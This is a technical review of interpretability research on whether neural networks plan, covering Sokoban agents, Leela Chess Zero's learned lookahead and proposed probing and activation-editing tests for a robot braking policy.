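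They then repeated this on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had faded sharply next to a negative square. Flipping the negative value preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, which is much better evidence of pruning than a few pictures.

If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other and only the stronger route stays active. Removing the weights between the channels for two directions left both routes active.

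### Part of a transition model

A transition model is a predictive world model. The weight $\alpha$ encodes the rule that a box pushed right from square $x$ ends up on square $x+1$, and the negative values at walls encode the exceptions. The network applies this rule even to squares without boxes and to pushes the agent never makes. It therefore does more than a robot that estimates friction by predicting its next speedometer reading, because the robot makes predictions only for the action it is already taking.

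Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only "some components of a transition model", which seems right. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and seemingly irrelevant changes to the board sometimes change its plan.

They also tested how the network chooses between routes. They started its memory with two unfinished routes from a box to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The agent loses 0.1 in reward for every step, but the network seems to pick whichever route connects first or most strongly, without calculating this penalty. Short routes usually connect first, so this hardly matters in ordinary levels.

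The team argue that the path channels work like a value function, and that their network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. The case that the network searches is good, since it generates candidate routes, discards the ones that run into walls and settles on one of the rest. But Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to score the candidates against an objective represented inside it. In this network, the goal of getting boxes onto targets mostly determines where the paths start growing. It is debatable whether that is an internal objective or just a good way of building routes.

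Two further results support this account of the mechanism. Earlier work had found that the network fails on some large boards, and the team saw that activity in the path channels faded along long paths on those boards. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, having previously failed on anything over 15 by 15. They also found the same kinds of channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points, though this replication was their own and all five networks share one design.

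### A chess network without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. It processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move, and this is enough to reach a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and uses attention heads to copy information between squares.

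Unlike the Sokoban agents, Leela was not trained model-free. An earlier network played games using tree search, and Leela learned to reproduce the search's results. Like MuZero's raw policy, it may have only absorbed the conclusions of that search. Jenner and colleagues ask whether it also learned to look ahead itself.

They chose positions where this was most likely. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the 22,500 (2.5%) that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. Each has a single best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. In their running example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

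Their main tool was activation patching. They changed the board slightly, such as by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela's preference for the right move dropped, the information at that square mattered.

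Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

Two experiments on attention heads suggest how Leela uses this information:

- One head in layer 12 often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million, and in over 10% of the puzzles the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect.
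- Other heads copy information along the lines on which knights, bishops or rooks can move. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could work out what the rook would attack from its new square. Cutting the connections out of that square, in the heads for the right piece, reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Cutting them in the heads for other pieces did little.

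Finally, they trained a probe to find the square of the third move from Leela's activations. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy is high partly because Leela had solved all the puzzles and each had only one good line, which left little doubt about the moves it would make. The untrained network is also an easy baseline, because it has learned nothing about chess. The experiments on attention heads are better evidence, since a network that had only memorized "sacrifice the knight here" would not obviously need to compute the rook's move two moves later.

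Jenner and colleagues say that they looked at one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Their results support the prediction claim for hard tactical positions but leave the lookahead claim open.

### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addresses both gaps with the same network. It sorts puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square, and the results depend heavily on the puzzle type. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, as happens after a sacrifice. When the three moves land on three different squares, no single head stands out. Of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, 83% had a capture of this kind, compared with 47% in the original set, so the mechanism they found may be partly specific to sacrifices.

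On longer lines, Cruz found that the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and hardly any in others. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though better than on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be about the limit of the network's look-ahead.

To study rival lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela plays about half the time. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. This is partly because probabilities add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. Still, it means that each line's later moves affect the choice between the two first moves. The layer 12 head also seems to treat the two lines separately, and they may compete only when the network turns its activations into probabilities. That would be a simple form of lookahead, although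 Cruz says he can't tell whether he is seeing real planning or "sophisticated pattern matching".

### Right answers that don't reach the board

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. By this measure, its playing strength rises slowly to a rating of about 1,100 after layer 11, then doubles over the last three layers to about 2,270. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified is at the start of this jump.

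In some puzzles, Leela's answer at an intermediate layer is the winning move, but its final answer is not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. Because Leela has 15 layers, some intermediate answers could be right by luck, so they kept only puzzles where Leela found all the later moves of the solution after the first was played for it. They then repeated the patching, attention-head and probing experiments and found similar patterns to those in the solved puzzles, although the causal effects were somewhat smaller.

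In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, but Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. The training target did not cause these mistakes, because the search that Leela learned to imitate would put nearly all its weight on the winning move. Leela's separate estimate of the chance of winning was also higher after the correct move than after the chosen move in 97.0% of cases.

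Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers have learned a preference for safe play that overrides the solution. When they steered the network's activations away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This alone doesn't show that the recovered moves came from lookahead, because pushing a network towards aggression will produce more sacrifices anyway. But a position usually offers many aggressive moves, and the network had to find the right one.

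Richens and colleagues conceded that an agent might know more than its choices reveal, and the forgotten puzzles seem to be an example. These puzzles also make it risky to infer from an agent's mistakes that it can't look ahead.

### Which networks this holds for

Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in several other networks, including DRC agents with one layer and nine passes or nine layers and one pass, and a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves. So neither repeated passes nor memory seems necessary, at least in Sokoban, if the network is deep enough. Their results for a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, a small version of the maze game, are preliminary and come from probing. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

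Taufeeque and colleagues traced the detailed mechanism only in DRC networks playing Sokoban, and warn that a ResNet, a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm. Sokoban is also unusually well suited to growing a path from both ends, because the boxes and targets show where to start, and most tasks don't mark their end points like this. Leela's mechanism looks different, with attention heads that jump between squares instead of paths that grow one square at a time.

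All of these networks keep separate activations for each part of the board. This makes it easy to store a future move at the square where it will happen, and may make planning easier to learn. The ordinary LSTM that Guez and colleagues trained had no such layout, and thinking steps didn't help it.

### From a board to a slippery floor

A policy that tracks friction faces a very different problem:

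| | Sokoban network | Leela | Friction-tracking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The whole board | The whole board | Noisy readings, with friction hidden |
| Actions | Discrete, with certain results | Discrete, with certain results | Usually continuous, with uncertain results |
| Rules | The same in every level | The same in every game | Different on every floor |
| Internal layout | 32 numbers per square in each layer | Separate activations for each square | Usually one list of numbers with no spatial layout |
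| Computation before acting | Nine rounds, or more if the agent waits | One pass through 15 layers | Usually one pass |

Planning takes less computation when the result of each action is certain. In Sokoban, a box always goes where the agent pushes it, so one arrow per square is enough to record a route. If pushes sometimes failed, the network would have to allow for several possible positions after each push, and the number of possibilities would grow with every step.

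A robot also has less to gain from planning. The Sokoban agent can walk in a circle while it computes, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. A sliding robot can't stop to compute, and a robot that brakes gradually can correct small errors as it moves. The robot hand that manipulated the Rubik's cube had even less to gain from planning, because a conventional solver program supplied the sequence of moves.

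The most important difference is that Sokoban's rules are fixed, while the result of a robot's action depends on the floor. In Sokoban, a push to the right always moves a box one square, so training can store this fact in fixed weights. The braking robot's simulated slide on wax took four quarter-second steps, the first covering 0.44 metres. On rubber ($\mu = 0.5$), the same simulation takes two steps, of 0.34 and 0.06 metres, so no fixed set of distances is right for both floors.

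A network that planned its braking would therefore need weights that use the friction estimate in memory to adjust each predicted step. An LSTM can do this in principle, because its gates multiply one signal by another. To find a planner in a friction-tracking policy, an experimenter would have to show that the estimate feeds into predictions for braking points the robot doesn't use. The Sokoban and chess experiments didn't need to test for this connection, because those games have no hidden parameters to estimate.

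## Tests that could separate a state-tracking policy from a planning one

To show that a friction-tracking robot also looks ahead, an experimenter has to find predictions about actions the robot doesn't take. The six tests below are proposed ways to do this with one recurrent policy. Researchers have already carried out parts of them, mostly on systems with a built-in planner or world model, and their results show how the tests could mislead.

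### A robot with two brakes

Suppose the braking robot now carries a load of unknown mass. It rolls at a steady speed $v$ up to a line on the floor, where it applies one of two brakes and keeps it on until it stops. The soft brake pulls back with a fixed force $F$ and never locks the wheels, so the stopping distance depends on the robot's total mass $m$. The hard brake locks the wheels, so the distance depends on the friction:

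$$d_{\text{soft}} = \frac{m v^2}{2F}, \qquad d_{\text{hard}} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

The soft brake applies a force of 20 newtons, which stops a 20-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres per second in 2 metres and a 40-kilogram robot in 4. From the same speed, the hard brake takes 1 metre on wax ($\mu = 0.2$) and 0.4 metres on rubber ($\mu = 0.5$), whatever the load. Training varies the load, the floor, the speed and the distance $D$ from the line to the mark, and the reward is higher the closer the robot stops to the mark. The robot taps both brakes on its way to the line, and a probe can then read accurate values of its mass and friction from the network's memory.

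A planner would predict both stopping distances and use the brake that leaves it closer to the mark. A reactive policy can make the same choice with one number, because the soft brake is better exactly when the mark is farther away than the midpoint between the two stopping points,

$$D^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{soft}} + d_{\text{hard}}).$$

For a light robot on wax, this switching distance is 1.5 metres. A network could learn how this distance varies with mass, friction and speed without calculating either stopping distance. A robot using that network would always choose the same brake as a robot that calculates both stopping distances.

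### The outcome of the brake it didn't use

In the restart test, the experimenter saves the simulator's state and the network's memory when the robot reaches the line, and runs the rest of the episode with the soft brake. The experimenter then restores the saved state and memory and runs it again with the hard brake. Repeating this for a few thousand episodes gives two stopping distances for every decision, one for the brake the robot chose and one for the brake it didn't. The experimenter then trains a linear probe to predict the unchosen brake's stopping distance from the network's activations at the moment of the decision.

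A planner must have calculated the unused distance by then, while a tracking policy has no particular need for it. But the tracking policy's memory holds the mass, friction and speed, and a flexible enough probe could calculate the distance from those. So a second linear probe should take only the belief and the brake as input. It can't multiply mass by the square of the speed, so it will do badly if the speeds vary widely. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has probably done the multiplication itself.

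Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used restarts of this kind in *FIRM-WM* to train a world model that plans from camera images. A recording shows only one future from each state, but a planner has to compare hundreds, so they reset the simulator to recorded states and tried several action sequences from each. On a task with a two-jointed arm, a model trained on both recordings and restarts succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for one trained on recordings alone. On a cube-moving task, the figures were 88.0% and 79.7%. When they paired actions with the wrong outcomes, success on the arm task fell to 16%, though they ran this only once. Shuffled outcomes would be a good control for the probe too, since a probe that scores just as well on them can't be reading the consequences of the brakes.

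Wu and colleagues warn that their reset restores only the variables that the simulator lets them set, not its full internal state. To see how much this mattered, they replayed recorded actions from 1,210 restored states. In 95% of cases, the replay's endpoint differed from the recording's by at most 0.15 of the margin that counts as success. A braking robot needs the same check, because a simulator may store some information about sliding contact that a reset doesn't restore.

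Random disturbances also complicate comparisons between actions. *WhatIf* (2026), on robotic manipulation, describes two models of the same world in which each action's outcomes, taken separately, follow the same bell curve. In one model, a disturbance has the same effect under either action, and in the other it has opposite effects. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) includes a proof that ordinary data can't show which of two such models is right, because each disturbance happens once, under one action. The experimenter should therefore use the same random numbers for both brakes, so that any difference between the two stops comes from the brake. The labels should also average over several sets of random numbers, since the robot can't foresee a patch of dust it hasn't reached.

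A planner could still fail the test, because its predictions may be good only for actions close to those it normally takes. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a small model to push a T-shaped block onto a target, using 206 human demonstrations. The model contains a policy and a dynamics model that share one internal representation. A version trained only on the demonstrations predicted the results of the demonstrators' actions about as well as one also trained on simulator restarts. For random actions, though, the demonstration-only version's average error was slightly larger than the error from assuming that the robot did nothing, and adding restarts cut the error to about a third. This limit shouldn't matter much with two familiar brakes, but with a continuous brake the experimenter should start with forces near the chosen one.

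The predictions may also reach only a short way ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a learned model on robot tasks that take 16 to 53 control steps. With a five-step rollout, the model reliably ranked an expert's next actions above random ones only five to ten steps ahead.

A probe may also miss a plan because it was trained to predict the wrong thing. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict their Sokoban agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes barely beat the baseline, although the network stores its plans square by square.

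A reactive policy could also pass this test if it works out the switching distance by averaging the two stopping distances, because a probe will then find both. The test can show that the network has calculated the outcome of the brake it didn't use, but not that it uses that outcome to choose a brake.

### Editing friction and mass

The experimenter changes the friction estimate in memory from 0.2 to 0.5 while a light robot rolls over wax. The switching distance drops from 1.5 to 1.2 metres, so with the mark 1.3 metres away, a planner and a reactive policy both switch from the hard brake to the soft one. As with the sliding robots, the changed action shows that the robot uses the estimate, but not whether it plans.

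The activity between the edit and the action is more informative. If the network predicts both stopping distances, each edit should move only one of them:

| Edit | Soft stop | Hard stop | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Friction from 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.0 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Mass from 20 to 40 kg | 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.5 m |

An edit to mass or friction will also change something before the action in a reactive network, because the edit has to pass through the layers in between. The change may be only in the switching distance, which moves with either edit. Finding a quantity that responds to mass but not to friction isn't enough to show planning either, because the mass estimate itself does that. The predicted soft stop should also become four times longer when the speed doubles.

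Cases where the robot's choice stays the same are useful. With the mark 0.8 metres away, the robot uses the hard brake both before and after the friction edit, but the stopping point a planner predicts for that brake still moves from 1.0 to 0.4 metres. When the choice does change, the experimenter can keep the friction edit and restore the pre-edit activity wherever the predicted stopping points are stored. If the robot returns to its original brake, friction was affecting the choice through the predictions; otherwise, it affects the action by another route.

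The controls are the ones Allchin used for the odd/even task, mainly edits of the same size in random directions. The edited values should also stay within the range seen in training, and a friction edit should not change the decoded mass.

The test would be invalid if the experimenter overlooked a second copy of the estimate. PrivilegedDreamer, by Byrd and colleagues, has two copies, for example. One conditions its world model, and the other, from a later prediction layer, goes to the network that picks the action. Editing only the second copy would change the action without changing the model's predictions.

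The effect of edits on predictions can be seen in networks that definitely contain a model. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* studied two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions from the models' hidden states, and shifting those states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions to match. This is a useful positive control, although object positions, unlike friction, are visible on the screen.

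### Floors and loads that training left out

Leaving one combination out of the robot's training, such as heavy loads on wax, is a weak test for planning. A planner with an accurate model should cope with a combination for which it has no habit, but so can a reactive network that has learned the effects of friction and mass. At a fixed speed of 2 metres per second the switching distance is $0.1/\mu + 0.05m$, so the network only has to add the two effects.

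Mixed floors, on which the sliding robot's stored formula failed, make a better test. On a metre of floor that is half wax and half rubber, the locked wheels slide 0.7 metres if the wax comes first and 0.4 metres if the rubber does. The average friction is the same either way, so a policy that averages what it sees will get at least one of them wrong. The robot should see the strips and know the friction of each before it reaches the line. If training included mixed floors, the test floor needs more strips than any the robot has met before.

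The scores can be read against two reference agents. A planner with the true physics sets the upper limit, and the best policy for uniform floors sets the lower one. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) scored planners this way in simulated systems of 10 or 20 interacting variables. Each planner predicted the results of its candidate actions three steps ahead and rejected those that looked unsafe. A score of 0 for unsafe choices meant the planner was as safe as one that knew the true system, and 1 meant it was no safer than one that assumed actions change nothing. In training, each action had set one variable. When actions set two at once, the best learned model scored 0.18 in the smaller systems, the competing models scored between 0.28 and 0.55, and a variant of the best model scored 0.73. All of these agents plan, so a poor score on new combinations may reflect a poor model rather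 than a lack of planning.

Madapathi's study also corrects an earlier version, which reported a 36-fold improvement in safety. The unsafe values in the earlier task lay outside the training range, so the task mostly tested whether a network could extrapolate to larger numbers. The robot should therefore face only friction values it has already encountered, with the strips in a new arrangement.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, compared reactive policies with a planner, a standard search algorithm that knew the true rules. The reactive policies had learned to copy the planner on half of the tasks. Scores penalized time spent acting and planning, so a score closer to zero is better. On a small box-pushing game, always reacting scored $-133$ and always planning to a medium depth scored $-45$. But always planning to a short depth scored $-306$, because a shallow search misses the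 long sequences of moves that the game needs. A robot that looks ahead, but not far enough, could likewise do worse on unfamiliar floors than one that doesn't look ahead.

In another experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the reactive policy on the planner's actions, and a controller that could choose between the two ended up using only the reactive policy. Planning's advantage on unfamiliar tasks disappeared once the tasks became familiar.

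### More time before the line

The extra-time test measures whether the robot chooses better when it has longer to compute. Guez and colleagues could hold their Sokoban agent still, but freezing the simulator while the robot is moving would give the network a series of identical readings, and it might treat each one as new evidence about friction.

A long approach avoids this. While the robot rolls at a steady speed, its belief about friction and mass shouldn't change. The experimenter reveals the floor beyond the line either 0.2 or 2 seconds before the robot reaches the line. A policy that has finished estimating and reacts in one pass should do equally well either way, while a policy that simulates the slide should do better with more time, and its advantage should grow with the number of strips.

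The camera and distance readings in this test should be free of noise, because otherwise the robot can use the extra time to average them. The experimenter should also decode friction and mass throughout the approach to check that the decoded estimates stay the same. Runs on uniform floors would show how much of the benefit comes from having more time to process the camera image.

As with the Sokoban agents, improvement with more time could come from gradual pattern recognition instead of search, and a network that looks ahead within a single pass might show no improvement. The training conditions matter too. Labiosa and Hanna gave their controller a planner to call on, so their results show when planning is worth the time, but not whether a planner would develop inside a network. The controller planned less as planning took more time. When they added a little randomness to the effects of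 actions, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. If the robot trained on noisy floors, where it had to act quickly, it may have had little reason to learn to plan. A negative result would then apply only to robots trained the same way.

### Changing an outcome that the robot rejected

Lookahead involves comparing predicted outcomes, so the most direct test is to change one of the predictions. The restart test shows where the network seems to store the predicted hard and soft stops. The experimenter picks cases where the robot uses the hard brake, then edits the predicted soft stop and leaves the friction and mass estimates unchanged.

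Suppose a light robot on wax has its mark 1.2 metres past the line. The hard brake would stop it 0.2 metres short of the mark and the soft brake 0.8 metres past it, so it brakes hard. The table shows what three kinds of policy would do after different edits. The planner compares how far each stopping point is from the mark. The averaging policy calculates both stopping points but uses only their midpoint. The plain reactive policy has stored the switching distance directly, so the edits don't affect its choice.

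| Edit to the predicted stops | Planner | Averaging policy | Plain reactive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard 1.0 m, soft 2.0 m) | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Soft stop moved to 1.2 m, on the mark | Soft | Soft | Hard |
| Soft stop moved to 3.0 m | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Hard stop moved to 0.2 m | Soft | Soft | Hard |
| Soft stop moved to 0.9 m | Hard | Soft | Hard |

The last edit separates the planner from the averaging policy. With predicted stops at 1.0 and 0.9 metres, both brakes fall short of the mark and the hard one stops closer to it, so the planner keeps the hard brake. But the midpoint has dropped to 0.95 metres, so the averaging policy treats the mark as far away and chooses the soft brake. The averaging policy is a borderline case of lookahead as defined here, since it calculates what both brakes would do and acts on the result. Such cases arise easily in a task with only two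 options. With five brakes, a planner would compare five predictions, while a policy with switching distances would need four such distances.

The main danger is editing the belief by accident. The predicted soft stop grows with the robot's mass, so the directions a probe finds for the two may overlap, and the edit would then also raise the represented mass. Varying the speed helps separate the two directions. After each edit, the experimenter should check that the decoded mass and friction haven't changed, and that random edits of the same size don't flip the choice.

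A null result is hard to interpret, because the network may keep several copies of its predictions or store them in a form that one direction doesn't capture. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) raises another possibility, that a network could predict quite well and still ignore its predictions when choosing an action. The paper studies world action models, which are robot models that predict future observations along with actions. It takes futures and actions that a fixed model has already produced and tests whether the futures help to identify the better action.

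Pandya did something close to this test with a planner whose workings are known. The pico-WAM planner takes a proposal from its policy, generates 256 variations, uses its learned model to predict each one 12 steps ahead, and carries out the first action of the best one. Pandya replaced the model's scores with the true costs from the simulator and kept the learned proposals. This increased the share of the target covered by the block by an average of 12.2 percentage points, with gains in all 15 training runs. Supplying exact simulator states for the proposals had no detectable effect. So changing the predicted consequences of candidates did change this planner's performance, as the test assumes.

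### Counting the steps

Simulation has to happen in order, since the robot can't work out its speed on the third strip before it knows its speed on the second. A wide network can simulate different candidates in parallel, but it needs depth or time to chain predictions, so it's worth counting how many sequential steps it has.

Wu and colleagues' planner tries 300 sequences of five long steps and, on most tasks, refines them 30 times. That makes 45,000 predictions for one decision, at least 150 of which must be made one after another. Pandya's planner needs 24 predictions in a row, 12 to form the proposal and 12 to evaluate the variations. LOAD, the beam-walking controller, has a recurrent layer followed by two small feedforward networks, and it acts every 0.02 seconds. It has far too few layers to run either search between two actions.

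That doesn't rule out lookahead in the robot with two brakes. Each stopping distance is a short formula, and a few layers could calculate both and compare them. The layer count is more useful on floors with many strips. A network with three layers between its camera and its brakes that handles ten strips as soon as it sees them is probably not going through them one at a time. The experimenter could also train versions with two, four and eight layers and see how many strips each can handle. If that number grows with both the depth and the length of the approach, that fits a step-by-step simulation.

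Counting layers can underestimate how many search steps a network can do, because a layer might learn to do several steps at once and a recurrent network can spread its work over time. At LOAD's rate, the network updates 50 times while a robot rolls for one second. Even if the network has enough steps for a search, that doesn't show that it performs one.

### Trying the tests on agents whose workings are known

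It makes sense to try these tests on agents we already understand before using them on a robot whose workings are in dispute. Three kinds of agent would cover most of the ways the tests could go wrong.

A reactive policy that receives the true parameters is the easiest negative control. Ren and colleagues trained a very similar policy as a comparison for LOAD, giving it the true inertial values and removing the recurrent features. With 8 kilograms on one side, it crossed an 8-centimetre-wide beam 78.6% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a version that had to estimate those values and 41.7% for one with neither the true values nor estimates. If the outcome edit gave a positive result on such a policy, the test would be too lenient. The policy's layers could in principle compare outcomes, so a hand-written rule for the switching distance would be a safer control.

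The second kind of agent learns to predict but acts reactively, and it's the harder control to get right. PrivilegedDreamer's hidden state is trained to make the next state predictable, so a linear probe might well decode from it the consequences of actions the agent doesn't take. But the actor doesn't compare those consequences when choosing an action. The restart test could therefore give a false positive for this agent, but the outcome edit shouldn't.

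*Fast-WAM* (2026) has a similar design for robots that use cameras, learning to predict video during training but skipping the prediction at run time. It performed competitively with leading methods and took 190 milliseconds per decision, more than four times faster than systems that predict the future first. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) reports that, in matched comparisons, Fast-WAM generalized worse than systems that kept predicting at run time, especially with few demonstrations and in unfamiliar conditions. That supports the idea behind the mixed-floor test, although the experiments compared whole systems rather than planning and reacting in one network.

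The third kind searches with a learned model. Pandya's system is particularly good for this because the same trained weights can run with or without the search:

| Training data | Reactive, target covered | With search, target covered |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 72.1% | 43.8% |
| Demonstrations and restarts | 71.4% | 78.4% |

The agent known to plan performed much worse than the reactive one in one case and somewhat better in the other, so performance would not have identified it. The comparison is imperfect because the reactive version took four actions between observations and the searching version took only one. Even with restarts, the planner was far too optimistic, predicting an average of 10.9 pixels of progress for its chosen plans and achieving 1.2. A probe trained on true outcomes would therefore have shown this real planner's predictions to be rather inaccurate.

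A search program labels its predictions, which makes the tests too easy to pass. The experimenter could instead put all the numbers the search produces into one long list, scramble them with a random rotation, and give the result to a colleague who doesn't know the rotation. If the colleague's tests can't find the search, failing to find one in the robot is very weak evidence that the robot doesn't search.

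Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the most direct published comparison of known planners and non-planners. They trained four agents on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker search with a learned model, DRC is the network that Guez and colleagues introduced, and IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent that doesn't show planning-like behaviour. For each agent, one predictor received only the current state and action, and another also received the agent's internal computations. Both tried to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

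For MuZero, access to its most-visited line of search raised the accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans gave a similar gain. DRC and IMPALA both gained moderately from their hidden activations. So the test identified the explicit planners, whose plans are easy to read, but it didn't separate DRC from IMPALA, even though there is now good evidence that DRC plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just be a more convenient description of the state than the raw picture. They trained DRC for only 25 million steps, which may have been too few for its planning to develop fully.

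For both DRC and IMPALA, running a copy of the agent for five steps in a learned simulator and giving the result to the predictor worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans. As with OpenAI Five, being predictable isn't a sign of planning, so predicting which brake the robot will use two seconds from now can't replace the restart test or the outcome edit.

### The tests and the four claims

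The table shows what a positive result would support if the controls held, along with the closest published experiments.

| Test | Tracking | Recovery | Prediction | Lookahead | Related experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart and read the unused outcome | Takes it for granted | Partly, since it rebuilds some outcomes from memory | Yes, if it beats the probe on the belief | Not by itself | Wu and colleagues and Pandya used restarts for training |
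| Edit friction or mass | Yes | No | Yes, if only the right outcomes move | Suggestive if the choice depends on them | Zhang, on learned world models |
| Floors absent from training | Weakly | Partly, from choices on many floors | Suggestive | Suggestive | Labiosa and Hanna; Madapathi |
| More time before the line | No | No | No | Suggestive | Guez and colleagues, in Sokoban |
| Edit a rejected outcome | No | No | Yes | Yes, and the strongest of the six | Pandya, with a built-in search |
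| Count the sequential steps | No | No | No | Can only count against long step-by-step search | Step counts from built-in searches |
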